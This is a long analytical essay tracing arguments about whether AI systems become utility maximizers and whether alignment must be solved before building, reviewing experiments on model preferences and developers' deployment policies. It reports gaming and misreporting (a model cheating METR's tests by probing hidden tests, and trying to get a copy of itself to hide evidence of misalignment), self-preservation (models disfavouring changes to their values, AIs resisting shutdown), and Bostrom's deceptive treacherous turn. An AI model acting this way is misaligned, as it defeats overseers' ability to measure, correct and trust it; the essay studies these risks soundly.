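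Thorstad also sets a high bar when he asks for proof that a *wide range* of agents would seek catastrophic amounts of power. Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument, which Thorstad criticizes, needs only *some* misaligned systems to do so. If companies run a great many agents, a small fraction could be enough. But Thorstad does weaken the claim that intelligence naturally leads to such behaviour. Anyone who predicts this behaviour now has to explain how training would produce an agent that cares so much about its goal and so little about everything else.

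### Goals are a premise, not a theorem

The early argument fails because avoiding sure losses does not require an agent to maximize some far-reaching goal. An agent can avoid needless losses without satisfying every axiom, and even an agent that satisfies them all need not have such a goal.

The step from far-reaching goals to instrumental convergence still holds, within the limits that Drexler and Thorstad put on it. An agent that cares about distant results and little else has a strong reason to gather resources and stay switched on, even if its preferences are incoherent. The chair-making AI would still disable the switch if it valued a chair at 0.9 on some days and 1.1 on others. Whether developers will produce agents like that depends on what they train and what customers buy. Since 2022, researchers have begun to test the preferences of language models by experiment.

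Most of the reasons for doubt were available early. The economist Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without completeness in 1962, and the philosopher Ruth Chang described the money pump for incomparable options in 1997. It was clear from Omohundro's 2008 definition that he was assuming goals. The mistake mattered in practice because anyone who believed that every sufficiently advanced AI must become a maximizer had little reason to work on systems with bounded tasks or incomplete preferences.

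## Whether trained models behave like utility maximizers, 2022–2026

If an AI's goals come from its training, how closely it resembles a maximizer depends on what developers train it to do. After 2022 the most capable general systems were language models, which are first trained to predict text. Nothing in that stage of training corresponds to the utility function that Omohundro and Bostrom described.

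### Predicting text

In this stage the model gives every possible next word a probability, and the training program makes the word that actually came next slightly more likely. Training does not rate states of the world as good or bad, and it does not reward the model for changing the world to make text easier to predict. The finished model writes by choosing a likely next word, adding it to the text and predicting again.

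Early writers sorted possible AIs into agents, which pursue a goal on their own; genies, which carry out an order and wait for the next; and oracles, which only answer questions. Scott Alexander recalls on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that they spent the 2010s arguing over which was safest. In September 2022, a writer called Janus argued in the essay *Simulators* that models like GPT are none of these. Given the start of a quarrel between two characters, such a model can write both parts, and neither character's aims belong to the model. Janus compared the model to the laws of physics, which apply equally to a person with plans and to a rock.

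This meant that asking what the model itself wanted might be a mistake, though a model could still do harm by imitating a character who wants power. Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and companies put most of their effort into training models to play one character, a helpful assistant. *Simulators* still fairly describes the first stage of training, but customers now deal almost entirely with the assistant character, and it makes sense to ask what that character prefers.

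### Reward as a shaper of habits

Developers train the assistant partly through reinforcement learning, which looks more like the old picture of a utility maximizer because it adjusts the model to increase a numerical reward. Alexander Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that this does not necessarily give a model the goal of getting reward. He calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can have only one. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimizer would skip the pizza to get the reward.

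Turner bases this on how training works. Training strengthens habits that score well and weakens others, but the score need not appear in anything the model reads. The finished model therefore has the resulting habits whether or not it represents the score.

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a system's behaviour directly without having it predict the results of its actions. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted online in response, the essayist Gwern had objected that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. A program that estimates the reward from each possible move and picks the highest is searching for reward. But the usual methods for training language models belong to the family Turner meant, so his argument still applies to the models most relevant here.

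Turner's argument is less comforting than it sounds, because a model whose habits all tend to raise its score will act much like a model whose goal is a high score, at least in situations like those it trained in. The argument is about the model's internal workings, which people affected by its behaviour may not care about.

### Fitting utilities to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether models choose as if they had a utility function, regardless of how they are built. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes, asked which state of the world each model would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

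Mazeika and colleagues then gave each outcome a bell curve of utilities instead of a single number, to allow for inconsistent answers. If two outcomes have average utilities μ₁ and μ₂ and variances σ₁² and σ₂², the model should pick the first with probability Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For example, if the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick the first outcome 84% of the time. They fitted the averages and variances to some of the choices and used them to predict the rest. The predictions were more accurate for larger models.

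Larger models also had fewer circular preferences. In the largest models, less than 1% of sets of three outcomes produced a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. In larger models, the utility of a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, was also closer to the average utility of its prizes. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

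The utilities fitted to GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also gave lower utility to futures in which their preferences had been reversed, as Omohundro had predicted. The results on power fit the early assumptions less well. Models moderately favoured outcomes that gave an AI non-coercive power, but this preference did not increase with capability, and more capable models were more opposed to outcomes that gave an AI coercive power.

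Thornley's work makes it easy to see a problem with letting a model answer only "A" or "B", which is that the model cannot report being unable to rank two outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues took decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but a model that wavers because it values two outcomes equally looks the same as one that cannot compare them. Their experiment could therefore show that choices are orderly without showing that the preferences behind them are complete.

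### When the question changes

Critics have mostly asked how much the answers depend on how the question is posed. Language models often favour an option because of its label or position. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, cites an experiment by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4 picked the same slot up to 91.67% of the time. If a model picks the first option 90% of the time regardless of its content, every outcome wins 90% of its comparisons when listed first and 10% when listed second. These average to 50%, which the fitted utilities represent as indifference. Asking in both orders therefore prevents a false preference but hides the influence of position on the answers. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) reports that innocuous changes to a prompt can strengthen or weaken such biases, usually for no obvious reason.

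Mazeika and colleagues had checked that their results held up under translation, rephrasing and unrelated text added to the prompt. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, varied the task instead. Five models had to make the same kind of choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The broad order of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two of the settings. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate at which a model would trade one for the other was 2.47 times the lowest across settings.

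Some of the values that had caused most alarm changed with the setting. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so in two regions when writing a video script, and in none in the other three settings.

A model writing a Reddit post may be predicting what a Reddit user would say. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate a change in preferences from a change in the model's prediction of what the user expects. Even so, their results make it hard to treat one set of exchange rates as *the* values of a model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the setting and Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, was the least sensitive, so greater capability did not bring more stable preferences in this study.

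In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used a test similar to Thornley's extra dollar. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote seven versions of each, forming a ladder from least to most attractive. After checking the versions, they kept 100 ladders and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. If a model prefers one version to another outcome, it should also prefer any better version to that outcome. A ladder passed against an outcome if the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

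On average only 59.5% of ladders passed, although the models picked the better of two versions about 97% of the time when they saw them side by side. A ladder fails if there is one small dip among its six steps, so even if each step had an independent 92% chance of going the right way, only about 61% would pass. But a model also passes if it makes the same choice whatever the version. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1%, and unusually flat results. The models' choices therefore contain many local contradictions, but the pass rates are a poor measure of each model's overall coherence.

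Without reasoning, the smallest of three GPT-5.4 models passed 25.3% of the time, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. With reasoning, the scores rose to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%, so the middle model still scored highest. These results show that a larger model is not always more coherent, but three models from one company cannot refute a trend across 23, especially if OpenAI trained the smaller ones on the largest one's answers.

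Ajayi and colleagues also tested a version of GLM-4.5 trained only to predict text. It passed 10.1% of the time, compared with 79.5% for the finished assistant without reasoning. This fits Janus's view that prediction alone doesn't produce a consistent character. But the gap may be exaggerated, because the researchers scored the text predictor from its word probabilities, which can reveal small dips that repeated one-word answers would hide.

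### Preferences that do not motivate

A maximizer also acts to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do this. They first repeated the forced-choice experiment with seven models and got orderly rankings that predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for checking. Then they asked each model to compete by writing essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

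Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%, so the incentive had little or no effect. The models could have done better work. When the prompt urged effort, their entries beat those written without the urging 76.8% of the time. Telling them they were "world-class" instead of "skilled" also helped, with a win rate of 61.2%.

The models did respond to some consequences. When winning would fund something harmful, their entries beat those written with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time, which is evidence against the explanation that they did not believe in the sponsor. Developers train assistants to avoid helping with harm, and that training may have produced a habit that the promise of a merely preferred outcome does not trigger. Turner's account of training explains this more easily than a single utility function that governs everything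 the model does.

The experiment also limits what the museum question can show. Naming the painting one would save is another way of stating a preference, and it requires no sacrifice. Zhou and Ackerman measured whether the preference affected the work, which is closer to what makes a maximizer dangerous. But their tasks were short pieces of writing, and a model that works towards a result for hours might behave differently.

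### Systematic and random errors

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) approached the question by examining the mistakes models make. A system that fails because it is pursuing the wrong goal should err in the same direction each time, while the errors of one that fails because it is muddled should scatter. The average squared error is the sum of the squared bias, which measures the consistent part, and the variance, which measures the scatter. If the right answer is 10, a system that always gives 12 has an average squared error of 4, all of it from bias. A system that gives 8 half the time and 12 the other half has the same average squared error, all of it from variance.

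Hägele and colleagues asked models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini questions about science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety, usually repeating each question at least 30 times. They calculated the share of error that came from variance, adapting the formula to each task. This share rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, but difficulty did not fully explain the rise. On the same science question, variance made up a larger share of the error in longer answers than in shorter ones, although both were about equally accurate.

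Model size had a mixed effect. In the Qwen3 family, random errors made up a smaller share of all errors on easy questions as models grew. On the hardest questions the share stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

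A rising share of random error can be misleading, because the share can rise while the random error itself falls. If squared bias falls from 4 to 1 and variance falls from 4 to 2, variance goes from 50% to 67% of the total even though it has halved. Hägele and colleagues showed that averaging several attempts also reduces variance, although a system that has already acted in the world often can't try again. Giving different wrong answers to a physics question is weak evidence about whether a model has a goal, since a determined person may also guess at physics.

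The most important limitation, which Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, is that they chose tasks in which the score measured what people wanted. They expect that when developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting consistent error will dominate as models improve, because a better model gets better at earning the wrong reward. Their results therefore give reason to expect fewer coherent failures only when the score measures what people want.

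### Training on outcomes

Scoring matters more now because developers increasingly train models on results. A reasoning model is an ordinary language model further trained with reinforcement learning on difficult problems, typically in mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the final answer. On long tasks, a model might write and run code for hours before the training program tests the result. Training then strengthens whatever led to success, whether that was a useful habit, such as trying another approach when the first one fails, or exploiting a loophole in the test.

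A system that tries another route when something blocks it is close to what Shah meant by goal-directed. Rewarding results and leaving the method open is enough to produce this behavior, without anyone writing a utility function.

In June, METR (2026) evaluated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in the time a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. The test consists of more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task disallowed. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret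 tests, and in another it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer.

| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It noted that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. It also said that OpenAI's staff had to approve the post before publication, but that this did not alter its conclusions. OpenAI did not dispute the behaviour. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that the company's own description of the model acknowledges cheating.

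Cheating on a test does not make a model a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. As he has since pointed out, a program that returns the expected test answers is an unintended solution, and the model that wrote it need not care about reward for its own sake. But the behaviour is still aimed at an outcome, and the model chose means that nobody had suggested. Hägele and colleagues had left this kind of error out of their tasks, so their findings do not conflict with METR's.

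OpenAI also told METR about incidents that went beyond exploiting tests, in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. Hiding evidence is useful to a system with almost any aim its overseers would oppose, so this is a small example of instrumental convergence. The break-in at Hugging Face in July, also during an evaluation, showed how much damage pursuing a narrow task can do.

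METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, because it thought OpenAI would probably also notice something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. This inference is reasonable for models that misbehave openly, but it gets weaker as they improve. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

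### The maximizer as a default and as a limit

AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) set out both readings of this history before most of the experiments existed. On one reading, language models have roughly human aims because they imitate humans, so the risks are different too, and it is hard to picture a chatbot consuming the solar system to recount its paperclips. The essay adds co-author Peter Salib's argument that an AI with its own goals might refuse to build a more powerful successor because it could not be sure the successor would share them. The danger might instead come from people and AIs competing for resources, as people do with each other.

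On the other reading, RL brings back the old danger. The essay compares the training of reasoning models to that of AlphaZero, which found strategies no human had taught it, and suggests that such models may drift from human aims. This is hard to reconcile with its claim that gains in reasoning came mostly from imitation, but the evidence from 2026 favours the warning. GPT-5.6 Sol did not behave like the hypothetical AI that keeps recounting its paperclips, but it did look for ways around rules that kept it from a good score.

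Early writers on AI risk were wrong to assume by default that a capable AI would be a utility maximizer. They mostly treated having one far-reaching goal as part of being capable, but it turned out that people could build very capable AI without giving it such a goal. Assuming that a present-day model has a fixed utility function leads to bad predictions about how it ranks outcomes from one task to the next and what will make it work harder.

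Whether AI systems become more like utility maximizers as they improve depends on what would cause the change. The evidence that greater capability is enough is weak. Mazeika and colleagues found that choices became more orderly with scale, but Ajayi and colleagues found no such trend in the GPT-5.4 family, and Zhou and Ackerman found that orderly choices did not motivate the models they studied. Training on outcomes is a more plausible cause. So far it has produced models that pursue the task at hand with determination, but nobody has shown that the pursuit continues after the task ends.

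That boundary offers less protection as tasks get longer. A factory would not have helped Drexler's translator, because its goal was only one second away. A model with a project that takes several weeks has some reason to secure computing power, keep its access and avoid interruption, even if it has no goals beyond the project. Developers are training models for longer tasks because customers will pay for them, so the maximizer is still a useful warning about where that training could lead.

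## The argument that alignment must be solved before building, 2001–2016

A maximizer with a slightly wrong goal is a disaster only if nobody can correct the goal in time. Early writers thought nobody could, so they wanted alignment solved before the system ran.

1. AI capability will jump suddenly from a level at which people can easily control a system to a level at which they cannot.
2. A misaligned system will behave well until it is strong enough not to.
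3. Nobody can correct a misaligned system that is stronger than humanity.
4. People must therefore know how to align such a system before they run the first one.

If a misaligned system would do terrible harm and nobody could correct it, alignment must be solved before building. The first system would have to work, however slowly people arrived at it. The other two premises, that capability would jump suddenly and that a misaligned system would behave well during tests, explain why people could not learn alignment by practising. If capability grew gradually, they could practise on systems of intermediate strength. Tests would reveal the faults of even a system that appeared overnight, unless it behaved well during them. Someone who rejects either of these premises can still accept the conclusion, but can expect to get much of the solution from experiments.

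Yampolskiy (2015) lists three ways a jump could happen. A conceptual breakthrough might let AGI run on far less hardware, AGIs might design ever faster hardware, or AGIs might become intelligent enough to improve their own software rapidly. He also describes a gradual route to a point of no return, in which people hand more and more decisions to AGIs that start out as obedient tools, until the AGIs are too difficult to replace even if they stop obeying.

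### The treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, describes a scenario in which AI gradually takes over driving trucks and flying military drones. Investigators trace accidents to the AI's poor judgement, and smarter versions have fewer of them. People conclude from good data that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a far more general AI in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and it behaves better as it becomes more intelligent. They let it out, with fatal results. In what Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn", an AI cooperates while it is weak, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough and begins to remake the world to suit its own goals.

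In the simplest version, the AI plans the turn from the start, because its makers would stop it if they knew what it wanted. Bostrom warned against assuming the turn must happen this way. An AI might let its makers shut it down if it expected them to build a successor with similar goals. It might even deliberately malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who examined it would draw the wrong lesson and trust the next system more.

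In another version, the AI isn't deceptive at first. Its goal is to make its sponsor happy, and it gives helpful answers and earns money because it knows no better way. Eventually it becomes clever enough to realise that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. A perfect lie detector would have cleared this AI during testing, because it had nothing to hide yet.

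The treacherous turn makes good test results hard to interpret. Suppose researchers think an AI is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and that an aligned AI would pass every test. If a misaligned AI would also pass every test, then passing 500 tests leaves the probability of misalignment at 50%. But if a misaligned AI had an independent 1% chance of revealing its misalignment in each test, it would pass all 500 only about 0.7% of the time, and passing them all would lower the probability of misalignment to about 0.7%.

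A planned treacherous turn requires almost flawless deception, which is much more plausible if capability jumps. Adamczewski likewise identified the discontinuity as crucial to the claim that a treacherous turn is likely. More tests would not help in the electrodes case, however, because the weak AI has not yet thought of the bad idea that the tests would need to reveal.

### Why the solution was supposed to look like proof

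In October 2013, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, discussed MIRI's strategy with three sceptical outsiders: Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell; the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt; and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. In MIRI's (2014) transcript, Yudkowsky accepted that a thousand successful draws from a barrel are good evidence about the next draw from the same barrel, but argued that ten thousand simulations followed by one real-world run are not draws from the same barrel. He expected superintelligence to change many conditions that nobody could have varied in earlier tests.

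He also worried about an AI that rewrites itself. Yudkowsky and colleagues had argued in 2010 that such an AI might need to make a million successive changes to its code without a catastrophe. If each change had an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the AI's goals, there would be only a 37% chance that the goals would remain intact after all of them. Raising that to 99% would mean cutting the risk per change to about one in a hundred million, far too low for ordinary testing to confirm.

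Yudkowsky and colleagues expected an AI to want to keep its existing goals. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he doesn't want to kill people. An AI with good goals would likewise reject any change that it knew would corrupt them. The danger was that it would wrongly predict a change's effect. Omohundro had made the same general prediction in 2007, though his website, Self-Aware Systems (2007), mentions exceptional systems that would want to modify their utility functions. The tendency to keep existing goals would also protect bad ones.

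Proof seemed to offer a way to keep an AI's goals intact through a million rewrites of its own code. In a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that a proof with ten billion steps is as reliable as one with ten if a computer checks every step. He noted that engineers use machine-checked proofs for computer chips because they can't repair a chip after selling it. Since programs run on almost perfectly predictable hardware, he hoped that an AI could prove that each rewrite preserved its goals. A theoretical model already existed in Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile.

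Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, set out the research programme MIRI built on these ideas. They wanted to understand exactly what problem an AI should solve, and why a particular design would solve it. They thought that theorists could start on the first question, though the second had to wait until there were designs to examine.

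They took chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because the position on the board does not determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which is to search every possible sequence of moves and replies. No computer can search them all, but without Shannon's idea it would be hard to justify confidence in any practical chess program.

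Soares and Fallenstein also gave an example of how tests can mislead. Researchers used an evolutionary program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The program instead turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the features its designers considered relevant would not have produced this solution.

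### Why an AI has trouble trusting its successor

One problem from MIRI's programme shows how hard it is to get the proofs. Suppose an AI called Ada acts only when it can prove that an action is safe. It is deciding whether to build a cleverer successor, Bea, that follows the same rule and uses the same system of logic. Ada can't predict everything Bea will do, because then Bea would be no cleverer than Ada. Ada has to reason in general terms that Bea will act only after proving an action safe, that whatever Bea proves is true, and that Bea's actions will therefore be safe.

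The hard part is showing that whatever Bea proves is true. Since both AIs use the same logic, Ada must prove that its own logic proves only truths. That includes proving that if the logic proves 1 = 2, then 1 equals 2. Since 1 does not equal 2, this amounts to proving that the logic never proves 1 = 2, and therefore that it contains no contradictions. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent logic of the usual kind that is strong enough for arithmetic can prove this about itself.

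LessWrong's *tiling agents* calls an AI's inability to establish this kind of trust the Löbian obstacle, after a closely related theorem by Martin Löb. Ada could avoid the obstacle by giving Bea a weaker logic that Ada's own logic can prove sound. But Bea would have to give its successor an even weaker logic, and a long line of successors would eventually run out of weaker logics.

People trust their own reasoning without any such proof because it has usually served them well, and an AI could do the same. Soares and Fallenstein expected practical AIs to reason with probabilities, but they reported that many of the same difficulties reappear in early probabilistic logics and that researchers had found only partial solutions. The Löbian obstacle blocks the most obvious way of proving self-improvement safe, but it does not show that safe self-improvement is impossible.

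Later researchers built self-improving programs without waiting for proofs. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, describes agents that edit their own code and are judged by programming tests. It finds that a version's test score can be a misleading guide to how much it can still improve. The tests measure programming skill, not whether an agent's goals have changed, so MIRI's original question remains open.

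### Before deployment, before AGI or before superintelligence

People often ran together three versions of the assumption, which set very different deadlines.

| Solve alignment before | What this version assumes | What people can learn from first |
|---|---|---|
| Any deployment | Even weak systems may do damage that nobody can undo | Theory and laboratory tests |
| AGI | AGI can overpower people, or will very soon become able to | Weaker systems in ordinary use |
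| Superintelligence | Nobody can correct a misaligned superintelligence | AGI itself, which may also help with the research |

In 2001 Yudkowsky expected the first self-improving AI to become superintelligent within weeks or hours. On that timetable, the deadlines for AGI and superintelligence were almost the same, so there was little reason to distinguish them. If going from AGI to superintelligence takes ten years, people have ten years to study systems much more like a superintelligence than earlier ones were.

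The early argument does not depend on its strictest version. In Bostrom's story, AI trucks and drones are in use for years before anything irreversible happens. Christiano and Grace tied their deadline to the *wide* deployment of advanced AI, and the gradual loss of influence they feared could happen without a single decisive failure.

MIRI's texts also qualified the claim that alignment had to be solved first. The 2010 paper predicted that it would become easier to learn how to reduce the risks as advanced AI came closer, so it recommended early work whose benefits would compound. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that most of the work of aligning real systems was difficult or impossible to begin without working designs. They also thought that people could leave part of the problem to early smarter-than-human systems if they could trust those systems' research, but that people would first need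 to understand enough to build a minimal reliable system.

Soares and Fallenstein also did not expect that system to be perfect. They wanted AIs to accept correction, and looked for preferences that would make an AI shut down when someone pressed a button, without giving it a reason to cause or prevent the press. Such an AI would undermine the premise that the first failure is final. But developers would have to get its willingness to accept correction right the first time, because an AI that resisted correction would also resist attempts to fix that fault.

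By 2016 MIRI was working on a wider range of problems. MIRI's *AI Alignment* includes the outline of a talk by Yudkowsky, which lists stable goals under self-modification alongside suspend buttons and AIs that have little impact on the world. Taylor et al. (2016) turned to machine learning, but still sought guarantees that they admitted might seem extreme, such as that a system would make no significant mistakes after a certain period.

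### Early objections

An online post from about 2010, *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, asked whether too much caution might itself be dangerous. A civilisation that refused to try anything without proof that it was completely safe might never develop the technology to survive a natural disaster. This is a reasonable objection to demanding certainty, but a weak one to waiting a few decades, since natural disasters that could end a civilisation are very rare.

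At the 2013 meeting, Steinhardt and Amodei doubted that developers had to build in safety from the start. Amodei imagined Google building a vision system that learned statistically, rather like a neural network, and asked whether a Friendly AI could use it. Yudkowsky was willing to use such a part if its learning algorithm was fairly well understood and it made no decisions, but a black box of evolving programs would have made him much more nervous. He was much more pessimistic about adding safety to a finished AI, especially to the parts that controlled how it rewrote itself. Steinhardt suggested that the more safety research had been done, the later in the process developers could add safety. If he was right, a project that had ignored safety at first could still use other people's results.

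Another objection was that alignment work done before anyone knows an AI's design may not apply to the system that gets built. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that their work might prove irrelevant but thought it riskier to make no preparations. Yudkowsky's experience supports the objection. He later described all his writings from 2002 or earlier, which include *Creating Friendly AI*, as "completely obsolete". But the objection counts more against the early research than against the argument that alignment must be solved before building. If people need a solution before they build but cannot work on it that early, the danger is greater, and the sensible response may be to delay building.

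Christiano questioned whether self-modification was a special problem. In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he argued that an AI with human-level judgement and human values could assess a proposed successor as well as people can, so people could leave the problem to it. He also thought that talk of billions of changes was misleading and that "tens" was more realistic. Ten improvements of 30% each would make a system more than 13 times as efficient, and it could then redo the earlier safety work better. With 20 changes, a one-in-a-thousand risk of corruption each time leaves a 98% chance that the goals survive.

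Developers could also have the old version monitor the new one. Christiano thought that one particular kind of bug, which subtly changes a system's goal while leaving its behaviour almost intact, was much easier to avoid than bugs in general. His case against prioritising self-modification is strong, but it assumes an AI that already shares human values, and building one is most of the alignment problem. An AI might also become good at rewriting code before it became good at judging the risks.

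Christiano also objected, more generally, that gradual progress restores trial and error. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, later explained the reasoning. If capability grows continuously, some systems will try to deceive people and be bad at it. Developers can keep testing a model on tasks designed to reveal deception, and slow down or stop when the results get worse. They can also align a system about as capable as themselves and use it to help align the next one.

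How much this helps depends on speed as well as continuity. Suppose deception becomes noticeable at one level of ability and undetectable at eight times that level. If ability doubles every year, researchers have three years to learn from clumsy deceivers, but if it doubles every month, they have three months. One reader of Kulveit's post added that people sometimes recognise a process as continuous only afterwards, because they had not known what to measure.

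Kulveit did not claim that continuity solves alignment. Even if people aligned each human-level system almost perfectly, they might end up powerless in a world they no longer understood. However small the steps are, one of them leads from systems people can overrule to a system they cannot. If Christiano's objection is right, people will have many chances to practise before that step, but Yudkowsky's point about the barrel is a reason to doubt that the practice will carry over.

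## Releasing systems and correcting them in use, 2016–2026

Researchers needed systems worth practising on before they could find out whether practice carries over. In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, listed faults that people could already study in ordinary learning systems, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because going around it takes longer. Over the next decade the leading developers went further and began to treat releasing products as a way to learn about safety.

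### From GPT-2 to a stated policy

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). At first it published only a version about a twelfth of that size, because it worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and fake news. It published larger versions in May and August while it looked for signs of misuse. It published the full model in November, having found no strong evidence of misuse.

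Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, made a more general argument in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). It expected methods for finding and fixing safety problems to be very hard to plan in advance, and thought some problems might not appear until systems were close to human level. It therefore argued that its researchers needed to work with the most capable models. This is a reason to build such models but not necessarily to sell them, and Anthropic had used the first version of Claude, its model, only for research for most of a year. *Core Views* also described a pessimistic scenario in which nobody could make advanced AI safe, and Anthropic's job would be to collect the evidence and raise the alarm.

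In *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025), OpenAI tied its policy to a change in how it expected AGI to arrive. It had expected a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world, but now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. Under the old view, developers could only practice for that moment by treating current systems with more caution than they seemed to need; OpenAI's example was GPT-2. OpenAI wrote that if progress is continuous, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because developers learn how to make the next system safe by using the current one.

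Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, disputed this history. He had worked on the release of GPT-2 and, according to Fortune (2025), called it "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. The facts support his objection, which matters because OpenAI had presented unusual caution as sensible only if a jump was coming, whereas the GPT-2 release was both cautious and iterative. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quoted a harsher wording of the same passage, in which the caution was "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power. OpenAI now calls the caution "outsized" and credits it with producing safety lessons.

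MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's “How we think about safety and alignment”* objected that OpenAI had not made clear what "continuous" meant for the pace of AI development. This objection is fair, since OpenAI expected AGI to begin transforming the world within a few years. The response also objected that OpenAI's plan for superintelligence relied on unproven assumptions, which OpenAI should take responsibility for proving.

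OpenAI cautioned that lessons from earlier models were useful but not definitive for later ones, and warned against assuming that current training methods would produce aligned systems by default. If a model became too risky, OpenAI might restrict it to trusted users or release only tools the model had helped develop.

### What Google DeepMind assumes about continuity

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), states its assumption more precisely. The paper relies on "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will not jump far ahead if inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly gradually. The researchers use this assumption to justify testing their methods on each generation of systems, since a mistaken belief that matters only at higher capability should show up little by little. It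 also lets them plan for the next few increases in scale and leave much more powerful systems for later.

The assumption doesn't limit how fast capability grows per year. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that AI systems will automate research and so speed up their own improvement. Today's systems might, for example, be five equal steps in capability away from a dangerous one. If the first step takes a year and each later step takes half as long as the one before, all five take about 23 months, and the last takes about 23 days. Progress is still continuous in DeepMind's sense, but nobody can study a system properly in 23 days. Shah and colleagues propose letting AI take over more of the safety work as progress accelerates.

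Their main evidence is that AI progress has been continuous so far. This is good evidence about a period when people did nearly all the research, but weaker evidence about a period when AI systems do it.

They also want safeguards against severe harm in place before there is clear evidence that a model could cause it, rather than waiting to learn from the worst harms after they happen. They want a second set of defences, such as monitoring and limits on access, in case a model turns out to be misaligned. They leave goal drift and the new risks of superintelligence to future work, so their plan doesn't cover the system early writers worried about most.

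### What developers have learned from use

People use products far more than researchers can test them. Suppose a model does something alarming in one conversation in a million. A test of 10,000 conversations has a 99% chance of missing it, but in a product that handles 100 million conversations a day, the model will do it about 100 times a day. Developers can learn a lot from these failures if each does little harm, but they would learn of a disastrous one only after it had happened.

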